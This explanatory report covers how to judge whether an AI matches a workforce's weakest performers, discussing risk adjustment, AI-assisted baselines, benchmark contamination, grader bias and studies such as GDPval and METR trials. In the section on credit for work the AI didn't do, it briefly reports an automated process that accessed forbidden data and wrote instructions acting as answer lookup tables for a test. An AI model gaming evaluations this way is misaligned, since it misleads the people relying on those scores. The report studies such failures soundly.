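Risk adjustment tries to correct for such differences by comparing each worker's results with what an average worker would achieve on the same cases. If the support centre resolves 80% of password resets and 50% of outage calls, each worker's results on those two types of case are compared with those rates.

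| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of calls | 80% resets, 20% outages | 20% resets, 80% outages |
| Expected resolution rate | 74% | 56% |
| Actual resolution rate | 70% | 60% |
| Difference | −4 points | +4 points |

Agent A resolves more calls, but Agent B does better on the calls each of them gets.

The adjustment can only use differences that the centre has recorded. If a supervisor always passes the angriest outage callers to Agent B, the expected 56% is too high. Value-added models have this problem even though they adjust for pupils' earlier results. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes a study that ran such a model backwards and found that pupils' fifth-grade teachers "predicted" their fourth-grade results. Those teachers couldn't have influenced the earlier results, so schools had presumably assigned certain kinds of pupils to certain teachers in ways the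 model didn't adjust for.

That test shows that something other than teaching affects the scores, but not how much it distorts a particular teacher's rank. The support centre could similarly check whether some agents' callers had complained more often before they reached those agents.

Adjustment can also remove real differences in skill. If the centre sends outage calls only to its best agents, the expected rate for those calls is the average for those agents. A typical agent in that group would get an adjusted score of zero, the same as a typical but less skilled agent who handles password resets. Assigning calls at random avoids both problems.

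### Work that the count leaves out

A call-centre agent who spends one hour of an eight-hour shift helping new colleagues has an eighth less time for calls. This lowers the agent's count of resolved calls, and the extra calls that the help makes possible are added to the colleagues' counts. If the centre replaced the agent with an AI because of the low count, it would lose that help.

Rare emergencies hardly affect a count either. If an agent takes 4,000 calls a year and badly mishandles one from a customer in danger, their resolution rate falls by 0.025 percentage points. A supervisor who knows about that call would probably give it far more weight.

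Output records can miss harm that appears after the recording period ends. In Harrison and colleagues' data on stomach and oesophageal cancer operations, 2.4% of patients died within 30 days and 4.5% within 90 days, so a 30-day record misses nearly half the deaths in a 90-day record. Similarly, a support call can look resolved until the customer discovers a month later that the advice was wrong.

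Supervisors' ratings can cover some of the work that output records miss, if the supervisors see it. A frequent, fairly adjusted count of output is probably better than one supervisor's rating for finding agents who are weak at the counted work. A rating may still be the only information on the rest of the job.

### Workers who use AI

Many output records now reflect workers' own use of AI, which often helps weaker workers most. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study of about 5,000 customer service agents in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled agents by 34% and had minimal effects on the most experienced. With that gain, a novice who had produced 60% as much as an average agent would produce about 80% of what the average agent produced before the assistant was introduced.

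In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of 673 German IT apprentices could use AI. The gains from AI tended to be larger on the tasks that apprentices did worst without it. They were also generally larger for apprentices who knew more about AI, so a ranking based on AI-assisted work partly reflects skill with the tool.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, found that AI improved performance on some tasks but harmed it on others that seemed about as difficult. An employer therefore can't work out how workers would have scored without AI by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of everyone who used it.

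A randomised trial of 573 consultants at the firm BCG shows most clearly how far assisted work can differ from a person's own ability. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes the trial but also gives the number of participants as 986, of whom 487 submitted work. One group got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and training in how to use it. The control group got training in Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer questions, and other public resources. The consultants then tried two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which the researchers had designed to be too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone.

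Consultants using ChatGPT scored higher than the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 points on statistics and 17 points on prediction. Those in the ChatGPT group who already had some coding skills did as well on coding and statistics as professional data scientists working without AI. But when both groups later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. Some of the consultants may still have learned something, but an employer who saw only the finished coding tasks could have mistaken some of them for data scientists.

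The consultants' scores measured what a person and GPT-4 could do together, so they can't serve as a baseline for unaided human work. If an employer compares an AI with such scores, the human side of the comparison also includes AI work. In the extreme case, a human agent who sends the AI's answers unedited gets the AI's own score, and the employer doesn't learn how well the agent works alone.

Suppose an AI assistant adds 7 points to the scores of the support centre's weakest agents, raising the 10th percentile from 57.2 to about 64. An AI that scores 60 working alone would beat the 10th percentile for unassisted agents but not for assisted ones. The assisted score is the right benchmark for deciding whether to replace agents who would otherwise keep the assistant, but any claim about what people can do without AI should be based on the unassisted score.

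Recording which workers have an official AI tool isn't enough to separate those who use AI from those who don't. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) reports on a trial that gave Microsoft's Copilot to half of 7,137 workers, and notes that people in both halves may have used other AI tools. If some agents at the support centre secretly used AI, others would fall in the ranking, and the lowest tenth might include competent agents who work without it.

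Testing everyone without AI would solve that problem, but months of using AI may already have changed what they can do. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers for three months. Two-thirds got an AI drafting assistant (Lichtenberg, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, 2026). After 90 days, graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the assisted lawyers' drafts 0.38 standard deviations higher than the other lawyers' drafts.

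On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who hadn't, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that the juniors' results included more high scores and more low ones. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". The evidence on juniors is thin. According to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), only 24 of them took the unaided test, including 7 in the control group. Google also supplied the tool and paid for the study.

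Other trials have found that using AI improves people's later performance without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, includes one in which medical students who revised with ChatGPT for a week scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without it. However, Scientific American reports signs that professionals in medicine and computer science are starting to lose skills. Testing current staff without AI can still show what they can do alone, but the weakest tenth may be better or worse than the weakest tenth were before staff had AI.

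## What distorts judgements of the AI's work?

Contamination, deficiency, biased graders and chance can distort an AI's score, just as they can a human agent's. These errors can favour the AI or count against it. Even small ones matter, because less than 5 points separate the support centre's 10th percentile from the average of its weakest tenth.

### Credit for work the AI didn't do

AI models learn from text, much of it public. If a test's questions and answers are in that text, the AI can recall answers that a human agent would have to work out. Suppose an AI solves 55% of the queries it has never seen and 95% of those it has. If a fifth of the test queries come from a public help forum in its training data, it will solve 63% of the test, but only 55% of the new queries that customers send.

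Answers can also leak to an AI after training. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes an attempt to predict the results of website tests with AI. An automated process for improving the AI's instructions had access to data it shouldn't have seen and wrote instructions that worked as lookup tables for the test items. Dooskin's team caught this in an audit. When they later tested human experts, they excluded anyone who had studied the published cases.

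An AI that gets the easier cases can appear much better than agents who are equally good. Suppose a call centre gets 500 password resets and 500 outage calls, and both the AI and the agents resolve 80% of the resets and 50% of the outage calls they take. If the AI takes 400 resets and the agents take the other 600 calls, the AI resolves 80% of its calls and the agents 55% of theirs. Both would resolve 65% if the centre assigned calls at random. The same thing happens when the AI passes a difficult call to an agent halfway through and the centre counts the call only on the agent's record.

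Staff may also correct the AI's work before anyone scores it. If the AI writes a reply worth 50 points and a human agent improves it to 65, the finished reply is above the entry standard of 60, even though the AI's draft scored below the average of the weakest tenth. In software, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that AI generation, prompting, manual editing and checking are often so intertwined that reviewers can't easily tell AI-written code from code a person wrote with AI's help.

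Output counts leave out the time people spend correcting the AI's work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied software work at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The AI made coding more productive, but the review bottleneck kept some of the gain from reaching the firms' output. At the support centre, if a human agent needs 10 minutes to write a reply and 6 to check and correct the AI's draft, the AI saves 4 minutes.

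The amount of output can also mislead. The AI developer Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, points out that AI may use more lines of code for the same function. In a 2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa still thinks that AI coding tools have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done.

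### Parts of the job that a test leaves out

Most tests give the AI complete instructions and ask for one piece of work. A human support agent also has to find out what a customer means by "it's broken", notice the next day that the fix failed, and take responsibility for a wrong refund. A test of single replies leaves these tasks out, so it favours the AI if the AI is worse at them than human agents. But the test also prevents the AI from asking for missing information or revising its reply after a complaint, which puts it at a disadvantage if the human work it is compared with went through several drafts.

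Automatic tests leave out even more. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, AI models try to fix problems in real open-source software, and automatic tests check their fixes. METR (2026) compared the test results with the judgement of four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

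The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so even good work often failed their review. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Without the human changes for comparison, an evaluator would have found a gap of 35 points and attributed all of it to the AI.

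Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

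METR had earlier compared test results with its own staff's code reviews, using 18 tasks and one model. The later study covers 95 tasks and has better-qualified reviewers, but its tasks are much smaller. Its human-written changes averaged about 17 lines, versus more than 500 in the earlier comparison.

Newer models also do better on benchmarks than on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

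Automatic tests can also be unfair to the AI. OpenAI warns that tests taken from software projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular fix, not every valid one. This had little effect in METR's study, where the maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one of the problems.

### Graders who know that an AI did the work

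Researchers test graders for bias by showing people identical work and changing only what they are told about who made it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and versions of the same passages by the AI model GPT-4. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two passages better matched a given style. The table shows how often the people and models chose GPT-4's version.

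| Labels on the passages | Human graders | AI graders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without authorship labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. Correct labels removed that preference, and swapped labels strengthened it. Swapping the labels shifted preferences by 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for AI models.

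The evidence from software engineering is mixed. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) reports that Gai and colleagues showed 1,026 engineers the same code. Engineers who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, a penalty of 0.31 standard deviations, which would be about 3 points at the support centre.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers, which found no detectable penalty. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write their own code. In Gai and colleagues' experiment, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, so familiarity with AI may explain the difference. However, some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message beside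 the code. Both experiments tested how engineers rate people who use AI, so neither shows how they would rate an AI that worked alone.

Seniority labels did affect the engineers at Microsoft, who rated the same code lower when its supposed author was at the most junior level than when the author was a principal engineer. In a comparison between an AI and new recruits, graders who know that the human work comes from juniors may mark it down, which would make the AI look better even if nobody is biased about AI.

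An AI label sometimes helps the AI. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) gave 254 readers a short story with a human label, an AI label or no label. The labels did not systematically change average ratings, but readers with more positive attitudes to AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written. Stories with a human label showed no such pattern. Butler and colleagues cite a claim by Schilke and Reimann that people trust an AI agent more than a person who admits to using AI for the same task. So a comparison between an AI and people who openly use AI might favour the AI.

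The bias in a real comparison depends on who grades the work. Managers who chose the AI system may be generous to it, and agents who fear for their jobs may be harsh.

### What graders can still guess

Blinding removes the label, but graders may guess who did the work. Suppose graders guess correctly with probability p and act on a guess as strongly as they would on a label. Correct guesses then push the scores one way and wrong guesses push them back, so the share of the label's effect that remains is

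remaining share = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Hiding labels removes their effect entirely if graders guess which work is the AI's no better than chance. If they guess right 60% of the time, a fifth of the effect remains, and if they guess right 90% of the time, four-fifths remains. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, correct labels reduced how often people chose GPT-4's passages by 7.5 percentage points, so a reduction of 6 points would remain if graders guessed right 90% of the time.

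Judges may recognise an AI's work more easily in support conversations than in literary passages, because an AI answers within seconds and rarely makes typing mistakes. Removing timestamps and standardising the layout would help hide the source, but the wording would still contain clues.

Writers can also change their style to look human. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), participants wrote opinion pieces with the same access to chatbots, but half had been warned that detection software would check their text. When 251 judges compared pairs of texts and picked the one they thought a human had written, they chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. The warning evidently changed the writing slightly. Since both groups could use AI, the result doesn't show how well people recognise text that an AI wrote alone.

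Graders may also guess from the quality of the work whether a human or the AI did it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. If graders of support conversations do the same, they would attribute poor replies to the AI and perhaps mark them down further, but would not do this to good AI replies. Blinding would then exaggerate the difference between the AI's good and bad replies, even if it had little effect on the average.

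### AI models as graders

Organisations often use AI models to grade large numbers of conversations because human graders are slow and expensive. The AI graders have their own biases. Haverals and Martin list earlier findings that these models favour longer answers and answers from their own model family, and that the order of the answers affects their choice.

A grader from the same family as the AI under test may also share its mistakes. If both have learned the same outdated refund policy, the grader will mark the AI's wrong answer as correct and a human agent's right answer as wrong. A grader that favours long replies, headings or bullet points can also give the AI an advantage over human agents, who tend to type short, plain replies. If a grader added a point for every 50 extra words, an AI whose replies were 150 words longer would gain 3 points without solving any more problems.

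AI graders can also be biased against an AI, as the 34-point label effect shows. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin had 14 models each write passages and grade the passages from all 14. The label effect was 26 points, and it appeared whichever model had written the passage. If the support centre leaves the words "virtual assistant" in its transcripts, an AI grader may mark the AI down more than a person would.

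The effect of order is easier to remove. Dooskin found that AI judges comparing two web pages tended to prefer whichever page they saw second. Showing each pair in both orders balances out this preference. Running the judge more times in the same order would only repeat the bias.

### Experts who disagree

Human experts can disagree so much that their ratings hardly distinguish good AI work from bad. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked six AI models to plan a study of how lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Each model produced plans with and without a package of research instructions and tools supplied by the researchers' own company. Two experts rated all 21 plans on a seven-point scale without knowing which system had produced each one.

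The estimated reliability of a single expert's overall rating was −0.15. True reliability is a share of variance, so it can't be negative, but an estimate based on how well two experts' ratings agree can be. With only 21 plans and very little agreement, the two experts' ratings can be slightly negatively correlated by chance.

The plans were also probably too similar for the experts to tell apart. Plans made with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39, while the two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by 0.67 on average. A disagreement of that size would matter less if some plans deserved a 2 and others a 7. So experts who rate similar AI outputs unreliably may still be able to tell a very weak worker from a typical one.

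If graders' errors are independent, an organisation can still measure an AI's average precisely by grading more of its work. If each conversation's grade has an error of 8 points, the average of 400 conversations has an error of 8 ÷ √400, or 0.4 points. But grading more work doesn't remove errors that all the graders share.

### Experts who agree but are wrong

An A/B test shows visitors one of two versions of a web page at random and records which version does better. Dooskin asked 15 experts with at least two years' experience of such tests to look at both versions and predict the winner in 50 tests. The experts agreed far more often than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.53 between pairs of experts. If each expert chose the two versions about equally often, two experts agreed on about three-quarters of the tests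 on average.

Yet the experts picked the real winner only 48.5% of the time, and their confident answers were no more accurate. The majority's choice was right in 24 of the 50 tests. The experts apparently shared beliefs about what makes a good web page that didn't predict what visitors would do.

Because their answers overlapped so much, the 15 experts provided little more information than two independent ones. For n judges whose answers have a correlation of ρ,

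effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 15 and ρ = 0.54, the effective number of experts is 1.8. Adding more experts of the same kind would hardly raise it, since it can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.54, or 1.9.

AI judges showed much the same pattern. Sixteen votes from one model carried about as much information as two or three independent votes. Judges that used different models or instructions agreed closely with each other (kappas of 0.74 and 0.88) but only weakly with the actual results (kappas of about 0.2).

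The study comes from a company that sells predictions of this kind, and 50 tests are too few to rule out a little skill among the experts. Predicting thousands of visitors' behaviour from two screenshots may also be much harder than judging whether a support reply is correct. But the results show why agreement can't be used as a measure of accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the judgements with something outside the panel, such as whether customers had to call again about the same problem. For the same reason, the agreement between graders that OpenAI reports for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, doesn't establish that their judgements are accurate.

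### People who believe the AI helps

Staff impressions of an AI can be badly wrong, yet many organisations rely on them instead of grading the AI's work. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

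Judging the AI's work is difficult partly because people have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI. At the average slowdown measured in the trial, a task that took 71 minutes with AI would have taken about 60 without it. A developer who believed that AI saved 20% of the time would have guessed 89.

The AI tools of early 2025 are now out of date, and METR's later results look better for AI. METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

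| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both confidence intervals from the second trial (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data) include zero, so those results alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial was missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several AI agents at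 once found it hard to record their time.

Measured time savings have moved closer to what developers believed in 2025, but beliefs have risen too. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, a figure METR treats with caution.

Because some people refuse to work without AI, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task and randomly assigned them one of two AI models. They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot therefore measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not over working without AI.

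## What can existing human baselines say about weak performers?

Evaluators who compare AI with people rarely recruit weak workers. Their human baseline is usually expert performance, an average, or the best of several attempts, all of which are above the low end of a workforce. An AI that beats such a baseline probably also beats weak workers at the same tasks, but one that falls short may still be better than a large share of the workforce, and the published figures seldom show how large that share is.

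### Experienced professionals

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and customer service representatives. Professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task pairs a request with a finished piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, that takes a professional seven hours on average.

These professionals were far from typical. They needed a record of promotion and management and at least four years of experience in the occupation, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants. Reviewers then checked each task five times on average, and the professional who wrote it revised it between rounds.

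For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's. The work was unlabeled, though a model's style sometimes revealed which was the AI's. The experts spent more than an hour on each comparison. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders,

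agreement = average of (1 − the difference between their scores)

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time by this measure, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Random grading would produce 50% agreement, so the experts were only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If every comparison has a right answer and graders err independently, 71% agreement means that each grader is correct about 82% of the time. An AI that did better work on every task would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. Grading errors pull win rates towards 50%, although graders agreed more about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

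The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval* puts the top model at roughly 74% against industry experts, which appears to be the newest result from human graders. The results table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for that model but doesn't specify whether experts or the automated grader compared the work. All three figures count ties as successes. Epoch AI lists wins separately, which matters near 50% because a model with 45% wins, 10% ties and 45% losses is level with the experts but has a headline figure of 55%.

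### One win rate, two workforces

A win rate against experts depends on how much the AI's work differs in quality from theirs and how much quality varies from piece to piece. It doesn't depend on how the rest of the occupation performs, so a win rate of 50% can't be converted into a percentile among workers.

Take two offices whose staff average 70 points, and whose best people, averaging 80, supply the baseline. In both offices, single pieces of work vary around the worker's or the AI's own average with a standard deviation of 10, including grading error. The difference between two pieces then has a standard deviation of 14.1. If everything follows a bell curve and there are no ties,

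win rate = Φ((AI's average − experts' average) ÷ 14.1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from the mean. The offices differ only in how much their workers' averages vary. The standard deviation is 5 in the first office and 15 in the second.

| AI's win rate against the experts | AI's average score | Staff it outperforms, first office | Staff it outperforms, second office |
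|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 63.7 | 10.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 80 | 98% | 75% |

GPT-4o, an older model, had a win rate of 12.5% on GDPval. That would put it near the 10th percentile in the first office, but ahead of a third of the staff in the second. Finding out which office better represents a real occupation would require measuring ordinary workers on the same tasks.

Win rates also don't measure how badly the AI loses. If an AI scores 90 on half its tasks and 30 on the other half, it wins half its comparisons with an expert who always scores 80. But its average is only 60, so a weak worker who always scores 65 has a higher average. So even a 50% win rate against experts doesn't guarantee that the AI's average is higher than the weakest workers'.

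Patwardhan and colleagues examined how bad the losses were for one model, GPT-5. Other experts rated work that had lost to the professional's, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% catastrophic. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and thought the AI's work was better. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the professional's. An employer could compare figures like these with how often its weakest staff hand in unusable work, but GDPval has no such ratings for weak workers.

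### The best of several attempts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses an even higher human baseline. It tests how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and learn from the results on eight research tasks. The model under test proposes experiments, a separate AI carries them out, and each run is limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best attempt became the baseline.

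Taking the best attempt raises the bar by an amount that depends on how many people tried. If n people come at random from a population, the best of them is on average at this percentile:

100 × n ÷ (n + 1)

On average, the best of two people is at the 67th percentile and the best of three is at the 75th, whatever the shape of the distribution. If each of the 24 experts did one task, there were three experts per task. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 8.5 points on the support centre's scale. Some of that lead is luck, and if luck caused half the variance between attempts, the same top scorers would average only about 4 points above the mean on a second attempt.

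Keeping the worst attempt instead wouldn't solve the problem. The worst of three people is on average at the 25th percentile, which here means the 25th percentile of researchers from leading laboratories and universities.

The strongest model, Opus 5.5, beat the baseline by matching the experts' best work with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn averaged its results over six runs per task instead of taking the best one, so the comparison favored the humans. This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 also outperforms the weaker experts in the study on tasks of this kind. The older Opus 4.8 had a ratio of 0.84, slightly below the best human attempts, but it could easily have done better than most of the 24 experts.

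The human results varied widely. When Jaffe and Sherburn pool them across tasks, they plot the median and the range from the 30th to the 70th percentile, which excludes the weakest tenth. Even a 10th percentile would depend on just two or three of the 24 people.

Those few might also have scored low because the procedure was new to them. An automated monitor checked every proposed experiment and rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per human run, compared with 0.5 per Opus 5.5 run. Three-quarters of the rejections in human runs were for vague descriptions. The share of people's proposals that were rejected was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider them clear evidence that the set-up held people back. But someone who never got used to the procedure could finish last without being a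 weak researcher.

### Adults in general

A percentile is more useful than a win rate for judging weak performers, provided it is calculated against the right group of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Google DeepMind framework for testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. People would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and the AI's result for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. The paper's profiles are hypothetical examples.

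Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. They also point out that the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample is hard to quantify. The same is true of the lowest score, which is another reason not to compare an AI with the single worst person.

Employers don't hire a representative sample of adults, however. If an employer hired only from the top 30% of adults on some ability, the 10th percentile of its staff would be at the 73rd percentile of adults. An AI at the 72nd percentile of adults would outperform 72% of them but only about 7% of the staff. In a job that mainly attracts people from the bottom half, the 10th percentile of staff would be at about the 5th percentile of adults.

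Even with a correction for hiring, measuring abilities is not the same as measuring job performance. In the study of programmers and cash vault employees, general mental ability was unrelated to everyday performance. Burnell and colleagues themselves consider it "absolutely critical" to evaluate a system on the actual work before deploying it.

The same problem is more severe for Romero and colleagues' proposal to measure AI against the whole world's population. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they use AI models to estimate how people would perform. They give a model the share of a known group that answered a question correctly, describe that group and the world's population, and ask it to estimate what share of the world would answer correctly.

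In a test of the method where the answer was already known, models predicted the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup, such as women or younger people. On a set of reasoning questions, their average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 if the subgroup's own result had been used as the estimate. On TIMSS, an international test of school maths and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. Errors for the world's population could be larger, because it differs much more from any of these samples than a sample does from one of its own subgroups.

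Their scale is designed for rare abilities. With a base of 10, a question's level is −log₁₀ of the share of people who can answer it. The level is 0.05 if 90% can, 0.30 if half can and 1 if a tenth can. The range from the weakest tenth to the median therefore covers only about a quarter of a level. An error of 15 percentage points in the estimated share could hide most of the difference between a weak performer and a typical one.

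### Whole distributions

A few studies publish results for people at every level, so a reader can look up how the weakest tenth scored. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, used a test in which people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose one of four words for what the person in each photograph is feeling. They took existing scores from 17,680 people and ran GPT-4o on the test 100 times.

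| Percentile | Share correct, people | Share correct, runs of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 50th | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 90th | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The advantage was largest at the low end, at 31 percentage points, compared with 6 at the 90th percentile. Measurement error in people's scores exaggerates the low-end advantage a little, since their 10th percentile would be about 0.52 without it. The photographs may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, but it had a similar lead on a newer test that probably wasn't, with 0.78 against 0.46 at the 10th percentile.

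The paper's figures for GPT-4o don't quite match. A summary table gives an average of 0.90 and a lowest run of 0.84, which is higher than GPT-4o's 10th percentile in the comparison above. GPT-4o is far above the weakest people in both sets of figures, so the mismatch matters little at the bottom of the human range. It matters more near the top, where a score of 0.86 would put an AI at the 90th percentile of people and 0.90 would put it above the 95th.

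### Repeated runs aren't different workers

In the table, the 10th percentile for people is the score of a weak person, whereas the 10th percentile for GPT-4o is the score of an unlucky run of a single model. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for people, and they varied because of chance rather than differences in ability. If GPT-4o had answered every question independently with a 90% chance of success, the standard deviation would have been √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 36), or 0.05. The actual figure was lower because GPT-4o tended to get the same photographs right or wrong every time.

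Akben and colleagues show the difference by letting groups vote. As groups of people grew to 90 members, the accuracy of their most popular answers rose from about 0.70 to nearly 1, because different people made different mistakes. The accuracy of groups of GPT-4o runs stayed between 0.90 and 0.93. The researchers compare these runs to asking one person the same question repeatedly.

So the AI counts as one worker in the human distribution, placed at its average score. The spread between runs is still worth reporting, especially for long tasks, where Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated attempts can give "wildly different results". An employer that wants to know how bad the AI's work can get should compare the AI's worst runs with the worst tenth of the staff's individual pieces of work.

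### People who do worse than the machine but still help

In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tested whether people whom an AI outperforms still have anything to contribute. The 73 participants were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 people who had attended a meeting on facial identification. Each participant rated 84 pairs of photographs on whether both showed the same face, and a face-recognition program produced a similarity score for each pair.

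Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two people. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. They then put each person's ratings and the program's scores on the same scale and averaged them. Adding the ratings of someone up to 0.092 less accurate than the program generally still improved its results, so a person with an accuracy of 0.855 could help a program with 0.947. Most people further behind made the results worse.

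Averaging works because the two make different mistakes. If the program's error has variance a, the person's error has variance b, and the errors are unrelated,

error variance of the average = (a + b) ÷ 4

Suppose a program's errors have variance a, a person's have variance b, and the two are uncorrelated. Averaging their judgments equally gives a lower error variance than the program alone as long as b is less than 3a, so a person whose errors have twice the program's variance still helps. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7a. Giving the weaker judge less weight would let even less accurate people contribute.

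Phillips and colleagues got the best results by averaging only when the gap was small enough and otherwise using the program alone. They set the limit at 0.092 using the same 73 people they used to measure the benefit, so it may suit that group unusually well, although a second test gave an even wider limit. The sample also mixes professionals with students, so its weakest members aren't the weakest forensic examiners.

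The people in this study rated the photographs without seeing the program's scores. Phillips and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who supervised a face-recognition system made it less accurate, because they sometimes overrode correct decisions. Averaging also requires numerical judgements of the same case from both the person and the AI. A support centre could average an agent's and an AI's estimates of whether a refund claim is fraudulent, but it can't average two replies to a customer. Dismissing every agent whose estimates really are less accurate than the AI's could still make the centre's fraud decisions worse.

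## How have AI developers judged whether a model matches entry-level staff?

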